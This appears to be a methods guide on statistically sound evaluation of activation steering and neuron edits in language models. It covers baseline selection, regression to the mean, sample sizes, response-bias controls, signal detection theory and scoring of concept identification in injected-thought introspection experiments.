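When a user asks for any number between 1 and 30, all thirty answers are valid, so correctness cannot explain why a model prefers one. Huang and Liu found that, of the probability each model gave to the thirty numbers, Qwen3-4B assigned 79% to 17 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 assigned 82%. Qwen3-8B assigned 53% to 15 and 47% to 17. An edit intended to make 17 more likely would have little room to raise its probability in the first two models.

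These models rarely chose 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 40. Huang and Liu searched for a neuron (a single activation inside a layer) whose removal would make 17 a more frequent choice. They set that neuron to zero on 20 new wordings of the request and sampled 32 replies for each wording that met their eligibility rule.

| Model | Eligible wordings | Replies of 17, unedited | Replies of 17, neuron at zero | 95% interval for the increase |
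|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 2% | 77% | 56 to 92 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 0% | 69% | 47 to 88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 15% | 95% | 66 to 92 points |

For comparison, they zeroed 100 random neurons with output weights of the same size. None raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. The comparison is imperfect because the effect of zeroing a neuron depends on how active it was as well as on its weights.

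The effect also appeared with new wordings that were not used to find the neuron. Huang and Liu had chosen the neuron for its effect on the range 1 to 40, so this result does not show that the effect extends to other ranges. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, zeroing the neuron raised the probability of 17 by 0.28 for the range 1 to 35 and by 0.03 for 1 to 38, but did not raise it for 1 to 45. Qwen3-8B already favoured 17 on some of the additional ranges, so the planned test did not apply there.

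A different set of edits on Qwen3-4B shows that the odds between two answers can shift without changing the top choice. Huang and Liu raised or lowered one of two neurons by a fixed amount on 18 prompts, and predicted whether the log-odds of 17 over 23 would go up or down. Of the 72 edits, 70 moved the log-odds in the predicted direction by more than 0.05 nats. Only one edit changed which of the thirty numbers was most likely, from 17 to 15, as already described.

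They followed up that edit by measuring the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit, after the model had written "1".

| Prompt | Before the edit | After the edit | Shift | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chosen for its switch | +0.39 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 17 becomes 15 |
| New wording, edit 5% stronger | +10.93 | +10.57 | −0.36 | 17 both times |
| Another new wording | +5.85 | +5.44 | −0.42 | 17 both times |

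The edit produced nearly equal shifts on all three prompts but changed the reply on only one. The starting preferences explain how the reply could stay at 17 on the new wordings. However, the wording and the model's own opening also differed between the prompts, so the table does not isolate the effect of the starting preference on the shift.

The study covers only three closely related Qwen models, with second-digit measurements for only one. The search for a suitable neuron failed on Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and none of the three models passed every validation criterion Huang and Liu set in advance. The study shows that influence and answer changes do not always occur together, but not how common this is in other models.

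### Choosing the items

The best items for detecting a shift have baseline log-odds near zero. A researcher could keep items between −2 and +2, where a shift of 1 nat changes the probability by at least 7 percentage points in either direction. Balanced pairs help keep the set from leaning one way. For each passage that favours "calm", she can write a matching passage that favours "tense" by changing only the decisive details. One passage in each pair then has more room for an increase and the other for a decrease.

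The researcher should fix the eligibility rule before she sees any effect of the intervention, and report how many items it excluded. For their final check, Huang and Liu wrote twelve new wordings and required, among other things, that the unedited model produce the answer 17. Only one wording qualified. They did not replace the other eleven or relax the rule, and they make no claim about how often the effect would recur. The rule was stricter than the measurement needed, because the log-odds of 7 over 5 would also have been meaningful for the five wordings that produced the answer 15.

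Some studies select items by the model's baseline answer. Kumar and Chopra test models with a note that endorses a wrong answer, and count a flip only when the model answers correctly without the note and gives the endorsed answer with it. They do this because the overall error rate mixes errors the model already made with errors the note caused. OLMo-3.1's error rate rose 37 points, from 53.2% without the note to 90.5% with it. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the note, 82.9% flipped.

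The second figure better measures how easily the note overturns a correct answer, but it covers less than half of the questions. It is also hard to compare across models. Gemma-4 was wrong on only 10.0% of questions at baseline, so its flip rate covers a much larger and probably harder set of questions. Kumar and Chopra report baseline accuracy beside the flip rate, which lets readers see this difference.

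### Regression to the mean

Selecting items by a noisy baseline can make a change appear where there is none. For example, a model might choose "calm" and "tense" with equal probability on each of 200 items. A researcher samples ten answers per item and keeps the items with at most three "calm" answers, to leave room for an increase. About 34 items qualify by chance, and "calm" makes up 26% of their answers.

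She then switches on a vector that does nothing and samples ten more answers for each of those items. The share of "calm" answers returns to about 50%, an apparent gain of 24 points. This is regression to the mean, in which items selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again. If she had kept the items with the most "calm" answers, the same vector would have appeared to make the model more tense.

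A separate baseline sample prevents the error. The researcher uses the first ten answers only to choose items, then samples new answers with and without the vector. Both new samples return to about 50%, and the difference between them is zero. The placebo group in a clinical trial serves the same purpose, because patients enrolled when their symptoms were unusually bad tend to improve whichever treatment they get.

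Conditioning on a correct baseline answer has the same weakness if the answers are sampled. A question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time will often be included, and one in five repeat answers will be wrong even when no note is added. This sampling variation is unlikely to explain much of Kumar and Chopra's result, because at most 2.9% of answers flipped when they repeated their steering experiment with a plain factual note in place of the endorsement.

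Log-odds computed from the same prompt have no sampling noise, so selecting prompts by their log-odds does not cause regression to the mean when the researcher compares the same prompt with and without the vector. Regression to the mean returns if she selects on one wording and measures the effect on another.

Choosing the best steering strength from many can also inflate a result. Kumar and Chopra's strongest setting for Gemma-4 flipped 10.6% of answers, but only 1.7% in a clean rerun. They warn that their confidence intervals for the best settings do not account for this selection. The researcher should choose the layer and strength on one set of items and measure the effect on another.

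### How many items the test needs

For sampled answers, a standard approximation gives the number needed in each condition to detect a change from probability *p* to probability *q*:

**n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²**

The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift of 1 nat takes about 70 answers per condition when the baseline is +0.2 and about 1,500 when it is +4. If the original "calm" vector really raised the probability from 98% to 99%, the researcher would need about 2,300 answers per condition to detect the change, but she collected 100.

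She can also run the calculation in reverse, starting from the number of answers to find the smallest change she is likely to detect. With 100 answers per condition and a baseline of 50%, a change must be about 19 points, or 0.8 nats, for her to have an 80% chance of detecting it. She should report this minimum detectable effect with any null result. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, found an effect on both tasks for GPT-4o and on neither for Claude. It describes the Claude results as "inconclusive nulls" rather than claiming that the effect was absent.

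A small estimate does not by itself show that an effect is small. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how prompt wording affects models used as judges, treated changes below 0.02 in its score as too small to matter. On judgements of relevance, 9 of 24 estimates were below that threshold. But 13 of the 24 came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size they reported, so the paper does not treat the result as null.

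The formula assumes independent answers, which usually means one answer per item. Repeated answers to one item reduce the uncertainty about that item, but not about how the effect varies between items. In the table's invented example, the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across items and the answers are close to evenly split.

| Items | Answers per item in each condition | Standard error of the average effect |
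|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 points |

Each row uses 1,000 answers per condition. With only ten items, even unlimited answers would leave a standard error of 6.3 points. If the model always writes its most likely answer, repeated runs give identical answers and add no information.

Huang and Liu collected 512 replies per condition from 16 wordings on Qwen3-4B and found an increase of 75 points. If those replies were independent, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 71 to 79. Their interval, which they calculated by resampling whole wordings, runs from 56 to 92.

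Scoring by log-odds requires far fewer items, because the researcher can measure the shift on each item without sampling answers. The number of items needed is about 7.85 times the variance of the shifts divided by the square of their mean. If the mean shift is 0.7 nats and the standard deviation across items is 1.5 nats, about 36 items are enough. She can estimate the standard deviation from a pilot, as long as the pilot items vary as much as those in the main test.

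## Checking whether the intervention favours one answer to every question

The "calm" vector may raise the log-odds of "yes" on "Are you calm right now?" because it raises them on every yes-or-no question. To check, the researcher can apply the vector while asking control questions, whose answers it should not affect. If the vector also makes the model more likely to agree that the Earth is flat, some or all of the shift on the calm question is response bias. A positive control or a larger set of calm questions would not reveal this bias.

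### The injected-thought test

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in experiments on whether models notice changes to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. He made each thought, a concept vector, by recording a model's activations on a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracting its average activations on requests about other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

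The alternative explanation is that the vector disturbs the choice between "yes" and "no" whatever the question. It might push every answer towards "yes", or it might make the model less confident in all its answers, so that a firm "no" becomes a weaker one. The lack of errors on uninjected trials cannot rule out either possibility, because the vector was absent on those trials.

To test whether the vectors made Opus 4.1 favour "yes" on every question, Lindsey injected them while the model answered unrelated questions to which it normally says "no". It did not say "yes" more often. Its answers became incoherent at high injection strengths, but not at the strength he used in the main experiment.

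### Conflicting results in open models

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections into Llama-3.1-8B shifted the log-odds of "yes" as much on control questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", as on a question about an injected thought. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The correlation would also be that high if the shift on the question about an injected thought were always exactly twice as large, so the average difference between the shifts is more important. That difference was −0.006 ± 0.033 nats.

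However, an appendix to the same paper gives the same two figures for a different experiment, which used 12 combinations of layer and strength and the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" The appendix concludes that there was no general bias towards "yes". Because the accounts conflict, the result needs independent replication.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked each model 20 control questions while injecting the ten concepts that had produced the most detection claims, for 750 injected trials per question. These are some of the results:

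| Question | Qwen, no injection | Qwen, "yes" with injection | Llama, no injection | Llama, "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | No | 0.4% | No | 0.0% |
| Do snakes have eyelids? | No | 2.9% | No | 11.2% |
| Do you have a special interest in fruits? | No | 22.7% | No | 0.7% |
| Can diamonds be destroyed by ordinary household fires? | Yes | 51.5% | Yes | 30.1% |
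| Can you remember our previous conversations? | Yes | 54.0% | No | 0.1% |

Among the questions that a model answered "no" without an injection, only the fruit question for Qwen and the snake question for Llama exceeded 3%. The fruit result may be related to Qwen's tendency to guess "apple" when asked what was injected.

Control questions that resembled the detection prompt revealed a bias towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. At one layer and strength, it claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. In the same format, it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were below the rate of detection claims at that layer. But when they showed Qwen a transcript and asked whether a different model had received an injection, at many layers it said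 "yes" as often as it did about itself. Answers to plain factual questions did not show this bias because it depended on the format of the prompt.

The transcript control was also flawed because its prompt was longer than the test prompt. At some early layers, Qwen answered "yes" much more often when asked about injections into itself than into the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that Qwen's rate of "yes" was also low for prompts about itself that were as long as the control. A control question should therefore match the test question in length and layout as well as in topic.

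Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a stricter design on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the vector only while the model processed an opening exchange and removed it before asking the question. With no further help, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. They compared these shifts with four kinds of control question:

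| Questions | Example | Largest average shift in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" and clear "yes" | Is Australia larger than Asia? | Under 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Confusing (the answer is "no", but the model is unreliable) | Do most spiders have six legs? | 25.8 points |
| Injected thought | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |

In several conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the detection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the controls rule out a simple bias towards "yes" but cannot by themselves establish introspection.

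They also show how a control question can overturn a result. In a preliminary experiment, they injected a vector derived from a model trained into harmful behaviour. It raised "yes" by 2.0 points on questions about the intervention and by 16.6 points on the ambiguous questions, so they did not count the 2.0-point rise as detection.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Lindsey counted answers, whereas Hahami and colleagues measured log-odds. *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), a post that re-examines these experiments in 14 open models, argues that counting answers can hide a bias. In the Qwen study, for example, the document's effect was a rise from 0.8% to 39.9%, which is a shift of about 4.4 nats in log-odds. The same shift would raise a 0.001% chance of "yes" to only 0.08%. A change of less than 0.2 percentage points on the clear-cut questions is therefore compatible with an equal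 shift in log-odds.

The ambiguous questions are better evidence against a uniform push towards "yes". A shift of 4.4 nats would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to nearly 99%, but on these questions it moved by at most 8 points on average. Unless large opposite movements cancelled out, the vector was not pushing every answer towards "yes" that strongly. However, these questions cannot test whether injection makes the model less confident, because the model is already undecided on them.

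Hahami and colleagues suggest that the bias affects small models and not large ones. *Introspection or entropy?* subtracts the shift on factual controls from the shift on the detection question. The difference averages only 0.013 nats across its 14 models, but it is large in both directions for individual models: +4.14 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, +3.27 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, −2.79 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo and −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Size alone does not explain this pattern, so a researcher needs to run the control questions on the model she is testing.

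In Qwen3-235B, the rate of detection claims ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the injection layer. Lindsey tried many layers, and his figure of about 20% comes from the best one. *Introspection or entropy?* averages over seven layers, which would dilute an effect confined to one or two. The injection strengths are not comparable either, because Hahami and colleagues scale every vector to length one before multiplying it, and Lederman and Mahowald do not.

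The timing of the intervention may also matter. In a comment on the post, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team objected that the post's injections stay active while the model answers, which adds noise to the answer. The team's design avoids this, although activations altered during the opening exchange still influence the answer.

In *Introspection or entropy?*, the questions that models most firmly answered "no" moved furthest towards "yes" under injection. If injection weakens every preference, a firm "yes" should likewise move towards "no", which the post tests with questions such as "Is the Earth round?" Several models moved as predicted, but Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B moved further towards "yes". Plotting individual questions by their baseline log-odds, instead of averaging by model, made the pattern clearer.

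Results from other studies fit this explanation. Qwen3-235B answered "yes" to the diamond question without an injection but only about half the time with one, although Lederman and Mahowald asked the uninjected question only once. In a replication on Llama-3.3-70B by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the explanatory document raised the "yes" rate to 97% without an injection, and the accuracy they report implies that the injection lowered it to about three quarters. But with a poetic document in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B started at 47% and the injection still lowered the rate, which a simple loss of confidence does not explain. Baseline certainty probably explains part of the disagreement, but the layer and the wording of the prompt also matter.

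### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say "yes"

Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate the ability to detect something from the willingness to report it. A hit is a "yes" when the thing is present, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it is absent. The theory assumes that each trial produces an internal signal, which varies from trial to trial along a normal curve, and that the respondent says "yes" when the signal exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average signals on the two kinds of trial, in standard deviations:

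**d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)**

**c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2**

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. The criterion *c* is positive for a respondent who is reluctant to say "yes" and negative for one who says it readily.

Suppose a model says "yes" on 60% of injected trials and 5% of uninjected trials. It also says "yes" to 55% of control questions asked under injection, although the right answer to all of them is "no". The estimate of sensitivity depends on which of these counts as the false-alarm rate:

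| Source of false alarms | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, no injection | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Control questions, with injection | 60% | 55% | 0.13 | −0.19 |

The trials compared in the first row differ in two ways, because the injection gives the model something to detect and may also disturb it. In the second row, the disturbance is held constant, and the model's apparent ability almost disappears.

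The second calculation assumes that the rate of "yes" on control questions is the rate the detection question would have shown if the vector had disturbed the answers but left nothing to detect. This requires both kinds of question to start with the same tendency towards "yes" and to respond equally to the disturbance. If they don't, the result is not a true *d′*.

For example, the rise from 5% to 60% is a shift of 3.35 nats. If a control question starts at 0.1% and the vector shifts it by the same amount, it ends at 2.8%. Using 2.8% as the false-alarm rate gives a *d′* of about 2.2, even though the vector shifted both questions equally. An easy factual control can therefore make a pure response bias look like excellent detection.

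A false-alarm count of zero also needs care, because *z*(0%) is infinite. A common correction adds half an event to the count and one to the number of trials. This turns Lindsey's 0 in 100 into 0.5%, and the 0 in 30 that Lederman and Mahowald found for Qwen into 1.6%. At the same hit rate, *d′* would be about 0.4 higher for Lindsey's result only because it came from more uninjected trials.

### Random vectors and mismatched concepts

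A norm-matched random vector, which has the same length as the concept vector but a random direction, tests whether any disturbance of that size would produce the result. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in his main experiment, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that, averaged over 16 prompts, random vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. With one prompt, random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, still much less than the 45.1 points for concept vectors.

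These comparisons show that the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the results. However, concept vectors might share properties that random vectors lack, such as a tendency to favour "yes", so vectors for other concepts are a more demanding control. Lindsey also tried subtracting concept vectors, which at strength 4 worked about as well as adding them.

*Introspection or entropy?* includes such a control in its concept-mismatch test. The prompt names a concept, as in "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" The injected vector is for oceans on matched trials and for a distant concept, such as masquerades, on mismatched trials. A model that can identify the injected concept should shift further towards "yes" on matched trials, whereas a general push towards "yes" or a loss of confidence should affect both kinds of trial equally. The test covered 50 concepts, each paired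 with the five most dissimilar ones. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between matched and mismatched trials.

This result counts against the claim that the models recognised the particular concept. It does not show that they detected nothing, because a model that detects only that something is unusual would also give equal results on both kinds of trial. Lederman and Mahowald argue for that kind of detection. The result would be more convincing with a positive control, such as a model trained to recognise particular injected concepts.

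The researcher can adapt the test for the "calm" vector by asking "Are you calm right now?" while injecting vectors of the same length for unrelated concepts, such as trumpets or justice. If these shift the answer towards "yes" as much as the "calm" vector does, the test gives her no evidence of an effect specific to calm. If they shift it less, she should report the difference between the shifts.

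### Matching control questions by their baseline log-odds

The control questions should have the same log-odds as the test question before the intervention, because the size of a shift can depend on that starting value. In this invented example, the "calm" vector weakens every preference and also pushes slightly towards "yes". The cells show the log-odds of "yes" over "no".

| Question | Without vector | With vector | Shift |
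|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −6.0 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| Do snakes have eyelids? | −3.0 | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Is a line a curve? | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Is the Earth round? | +6.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| **Are you calm right now?** | −3.0 | −0.2 | +2.8 |

The control questions follow a straight line:

**shift = 0.4 − 0.4 × baseline log-odds**

The first term, 0.4, is the push towards "yes" on a question where the model is undecided. The second term is the loss of confidence, which moves the answer back towards undecided by 0.4 nats for every nat of initial preference. For a question that starts at −3.0, the line predicts a shift of 1.6 nats. The calm question moved by 2.8 nats, which leaves 1.2 nats that the general disturbance does not explain.

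The choice of control would have changed the conclusion. If the researcher had asked only whether the Earth is flat, she would have subtracted 2.8 and found no effect. If she had asked only whether a line is a curve, she would have subtracted 0.4 and doubled the estimate to 2.4.

To use this method, she measures the baseline log-odds of a large pool of questions, then keeps a few dozen whose baselines fall on both sides of the test question's. Some should have the same form as the test question, such as "Are you hungry right now?", because Qwen's answers about hands and cows show that the form itself can create a bias. She should leave out questions that a calmer model might answer differently, such as "Are you in a hurry?" The control questions will not lie exactly on a line, so the shift on the calm question counts as evidence only if it falls clearly outside their scatter.

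Reversing the question gives her a second estimate. Suppose "Are you tense right now?" also starts at −3.0 and shifts by +0.4. The general disturbance should have moved it by 1.6, so the vector lowered the log-odds of "yes" by 1.2 nats relative to that expected shift. Half the difference between the two questions' shifts, (2.8 − 0.4) / 2, is also 1.2, and anything that raises "yes" equally on both questions cancels out. This works only if the two questions start at similar log-odds.

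### Abstention

If a forced-choice test includes an option such as "unknown" or "cannot be determined", an intervention can bias the results by making the model choose that option more often. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social stereotypes. Each BBQ item describes two people from different groups and asks a question that can be answered with either person or "unknown". In ambiguous items, the passage doesn't give enough information to choose a person, so "unknown" is correct. Disambiguated items add the information needed to identify the right person.

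The score on ambiguous items is a product of two quantities:

**score = answer rate × (2p − 1)**

The answer rate is the share of items on which the model names a person, and *p* is the share of those answers that match the stereotype. Suppose a model names a person on 90% of ambiguous items and follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers. Its score is 0.90 × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 0.36. A steering vector then lowers the answer rate to 45% and leaves *p* at 70%. The score falls to 0.18, so the bias appears to have halved, although the remaining answers are as biased as before.

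Li and colleagues removed a stereotype direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations and tested it on 28,824 items in 11 categories. The score for ambiguous items fell in every category, by an average of 0.143. The score for disambiguated items, which leaves out "unknown" answers, fell in eight categories, rose in two and did not change in one, with an average fall of 0.020.

On ambiguous items about religion, the score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072, while the answer rate dropped from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing each score by its answer rate shows that the stereotyped share of the answers the model gave rose from about 54% to 57%. The score didn't reflect this small increase in bias because the model answered much less often.

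The disambiguated items show that the intervention favoured "unknown" even when the correct answer was available, so the model had not simply become more careful. In a six-category test, the intervention changed 23.1% of answers to "unknown" on ambiguous items, where that was correct, and 20.8% on disambiguated items, where it was wrong. Accuracy on the disambiguated religion items fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. Comparing the vector with a random direction would not have exposed the problem, since the random direction left results on one category almost unchanged. An instruction to abstain, without steering, had an effect similar to the vector's. It raised "unknown" answers on items about age from 2.1% to 23.4% and lowered the overall rate of stereotyped answers from 52.1% to 32.4%.

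Scoring only the items that the model still answers is also a problem, because the intervention changes which items it answers. In one comparison, the disambiguated score appeared to worsen by 0.086, but the change fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues reweighted the question templates to match the original mix of answered items.

This problem occurs in only some settings. The change in the answer rate accounted for more than half of the effect in only 17% of 99 combinations of settings, and its median share was 4%. Llama-3.2-3B's answer rate barely changed, while its preference score fell in all six categories tested. Li and colleagues also found no such shift on StereoSet, another stereotype benchmark, whose third option is an irrelevant sentence rather than a way to abstain.

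If the "calm" test offers "neither" as a third option, the researcher should report how often the model chooses it with and without the vector. She should also report the log-odds of "calm" over "tense" on every item, including those where the model chooses "neither", so that she compares the two conditions on the same items. A few passages that plainly describe a calm or a tense person would help too. "Neither" is the wrong answer for these, so if the model chooses it more often with the vector, the increase is a side effect.

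## Scoring identification tasks when the model has favourite guesses

An injected vector can push a model towards answering "yes" when asked if it notices an injection, whether or not it can detect one. *Introspection or confusion?* concludes that such steering noise, rather than introspection, explains the apparent success of small models. Researchers have therefore replaced "Did you detect something?" with questions such as "Which concept did I inject?" or "Which sentence did I change?" A push towards "yes" cannot help a model answer these, but the model may still favour certain answers, such as the word "apple" or the third sentence.

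### Reading a confusion matrix

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a question of this kind. They injected one of nine concepts, again removing the vector before the question, and asked for the concept's number on a list that also included "no injection". They repeated each trial with the list in five random orders to reduce the effect of the model's preferences for particular digits or positions. They then excluded "no injection" and rescaled the probabilities of the other nine answers to add up to 1.

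These probabilities come from layer 62 of 64, read with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations. Information about the concept drops in the last layers, so the results show what a researcher can extract from the model rather than what the model would write.

A confusion matrix has one row for each injected concept and one column for each guess, so correct guesses lie on the diagonal. The table summarises the matrix for the prompt that included the document about access to earlier states. The rates on other trials are calculated from the two columns before them.

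| Concept | Guessed on its own trials | Guessed on all trials | Guessed on other trials | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 35.9% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 24.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 8.1 |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 1.9 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 0.6 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
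| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

The model guessed "programming" on more than a third of the trials with other concepts, but almost never guessed "love" unless love was injected. The diagonal leaves out these wrong guesses, so on its own it makes "programming" look like a near-perfect success and "love" like a partial failure.

### Accuracy, lift and mutual information

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are correct. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected each concept equally often, so accuracy is the average of the diagonal, 29.7%. "Programming" and "truth" account for almost three quarters of the correct guesses.

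When nine concepts appear equally often, chance accuracy is one in nine, or 11.1%, even for a model with strong favourites. If the model guesses "programming" every time, it is right on all the programming trials and wrong on all the others. Favourites therefore don't change the overall accuracy expected by chance, but they can distort the score for a single concept.

Lift compares a concept's rate on its own trials with its rate on all trials:

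**lift = P(guess is c | c injected) / P(guess is c)**

A lift of 1 means that injecting the concept did not change how often the model guessed it. With nine concepts injected equally often, lift cannot exceed 9, and dividing it by 9 gives the probability that a guess of that concept is correct. A guess of "love" is correct about 89% of the time, but a guess of "programming" only about 26%. Lift is unreliable for rare guesses. The lift of 2.1 for "cats" comes from comparing 0.4% with 0.2%, and the model almost never identified cats.

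Mutual information summarises the whole matrix in one number, the average reduction in uncertainty about the guess from knowing the injected concept. It is the same in the other direction, from guess to concept. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, in bits:

**H = −sum of p × log₂(p) over the possible guesses**

**mutual information = H(guesses over all trials) − average H(guesses within each row)**

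One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Nine equally likely concepts have an entropy of log₂(9) = 3.17 bits, which is the most information the guesses can give about the correct concept. Four imaginary models show how mutual information differs from accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 3.17 bits |
| Always guesses "programming" | 11.1% | 0 |
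| Guesses evenly at random | 11.1% | 0 |
| Always names the next concept on a fixed list | 0% | 3.17 bits |

The last model is always wrong, but anyone who knows the rule can identify the injected concept from its guesses every time. Mutual information therefore measures whether the guesses depend on the concept, not whether they are correct.

In the matrix for Qwen, the guesses convey 1.05 bits of information about the concept, 33% of the maximum. Seeing a guess reduces the uncertainty from nine equally likely concepts to the equivalent of about 4.3. The favourites account for part of the shortfall. Three quarters of the guesses are "programming" or "truth", so the entropy of the guesses over all trials is only about 2.06 bits, and they could not have conveyed more than that.

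The result also depends on the prompt. Without the document, the mutual information was 0.61 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. With that prompt, the model identified "death" 89% of the time, compared with 5.9% in the table. A low score for one concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about it.

### Default guesses

When a model names a concept freely, its favourite guess may not be on any of the researcher's lists. Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 trials in which Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injected thought but named the wrong concept. It said "apple" in 74.8% of them. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess of Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%.

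A baseline with the same prompt but no injected vector would not have revealed this favourite, because Qwen's probability for "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer. Other prompts revealed it only with certain wordings. Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word" and 2.4% after "Pick a random word". A content-free prompt can therefore fail to reveal a favourite that appears only after the model has claimed a detection.

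Wrong guesses other than "apple" also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the models detected only that something was unusual, because models with partial access to the content should have made wrong guesses related to the injected concept.

A word in the prompt can also become a favourite guess. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, Qwen's rate of correct identification at one layer rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. Priming the model with a different concept would show how much of the gain in identification came from repeating the primed word.

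### Forced identification

A model that denies noticing anything usually does not name a concept, so its identification score depends partly on its willingness to report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate identification from willingness to report by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". The forced identification rate is the share of injected trials on which the model continues with the right concept.

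In their tests of Gemma3-27B at one injection strength, the model reported an injection on 10.8% of trials and also named it correctly on 4.6%. They then removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. The two rates rose to 63.8% and 24.1%, while false reports without an injection rose from 0% to 7.3%. Judged by the share of all trials with a correctly named injection, identification improved fivefold. But the share of reports with the right name fell from about 43% to 38%, so the model mainly became more likely to report an injection.

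Forced identification is likely to produce more default guesses, because the opening demands a guess even from a model that has no information. The injected vector can also produce the right word directly. Macar and colleagues point out that it is unsurprising if a model writes "bread" after someone adds a "bread" direction in a late layer. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) avoid naming tasks for this reason in *Detecting the Disturbance*. Lederman and Mahowald found that correct identification in Qwen3-235B dropped sharply when they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through the reply.

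The numbered list used by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues is better protected because the injected vector is no longer active when the model answers. The right digit also changes with each shuffle, so a push towards the word "bread" does not select a digit. However, they acknowledge that the injected content may persist in the model's stored activations and influence the choice without the model recognising it as injected.

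### A chance level that keeps the favourites

Suppose a researcher injects "calm" on 50 of 100 trials, and "ocean" and "justice" on 25 each. The model guesses "calm" 80 times and each of the others 10 times, and 48 of its guesses are correct. Compared with one in three, 48% looks convincing (p ≈ 0.002). But guesses with those frequencies would often be correct even if they had nothing to do with the injections:

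**0.50 × 80 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 45 correct**

A permutation test finds this chance level and the variation around it. The researcher leaves the guesses as they are, shuffles the record of which concept she injected on which trial, and counts the correct guesses again. After several thousand shuffles, she has the distribution of scores for a model with the same favourite guesses and no information about the injected concept. In this example, about 23% of shuffles give 48 or more correct guesses, so the result is no evidence of identification.

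The test uses guesses from injected trials, so it also preserves a favourite like "apple" that appears only under injection. The same shuffles also work for mutual information, which is rarely zero in a finite sample. With nine concepts, a model that guesses evenly at random would average about 0.23 bits over 200 sampled answers and about 0.05 bits over 900.

If a researcher injects each concept equally often, the average score over shuffles is one divided by the number of concepts, but she still needs the shuffles to see how much the score varies. Trials that share a vector or a prompt are not independent, so she should shuffle them as a group. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues permuted whole groups of prompts when they tested whether prompts that improved detection also improved identification. They found a correlation of 0.68 for the 32-billion-parameter model (p = 0.007) but no significant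 correlation for two larger models.

### Locating the changed sentence

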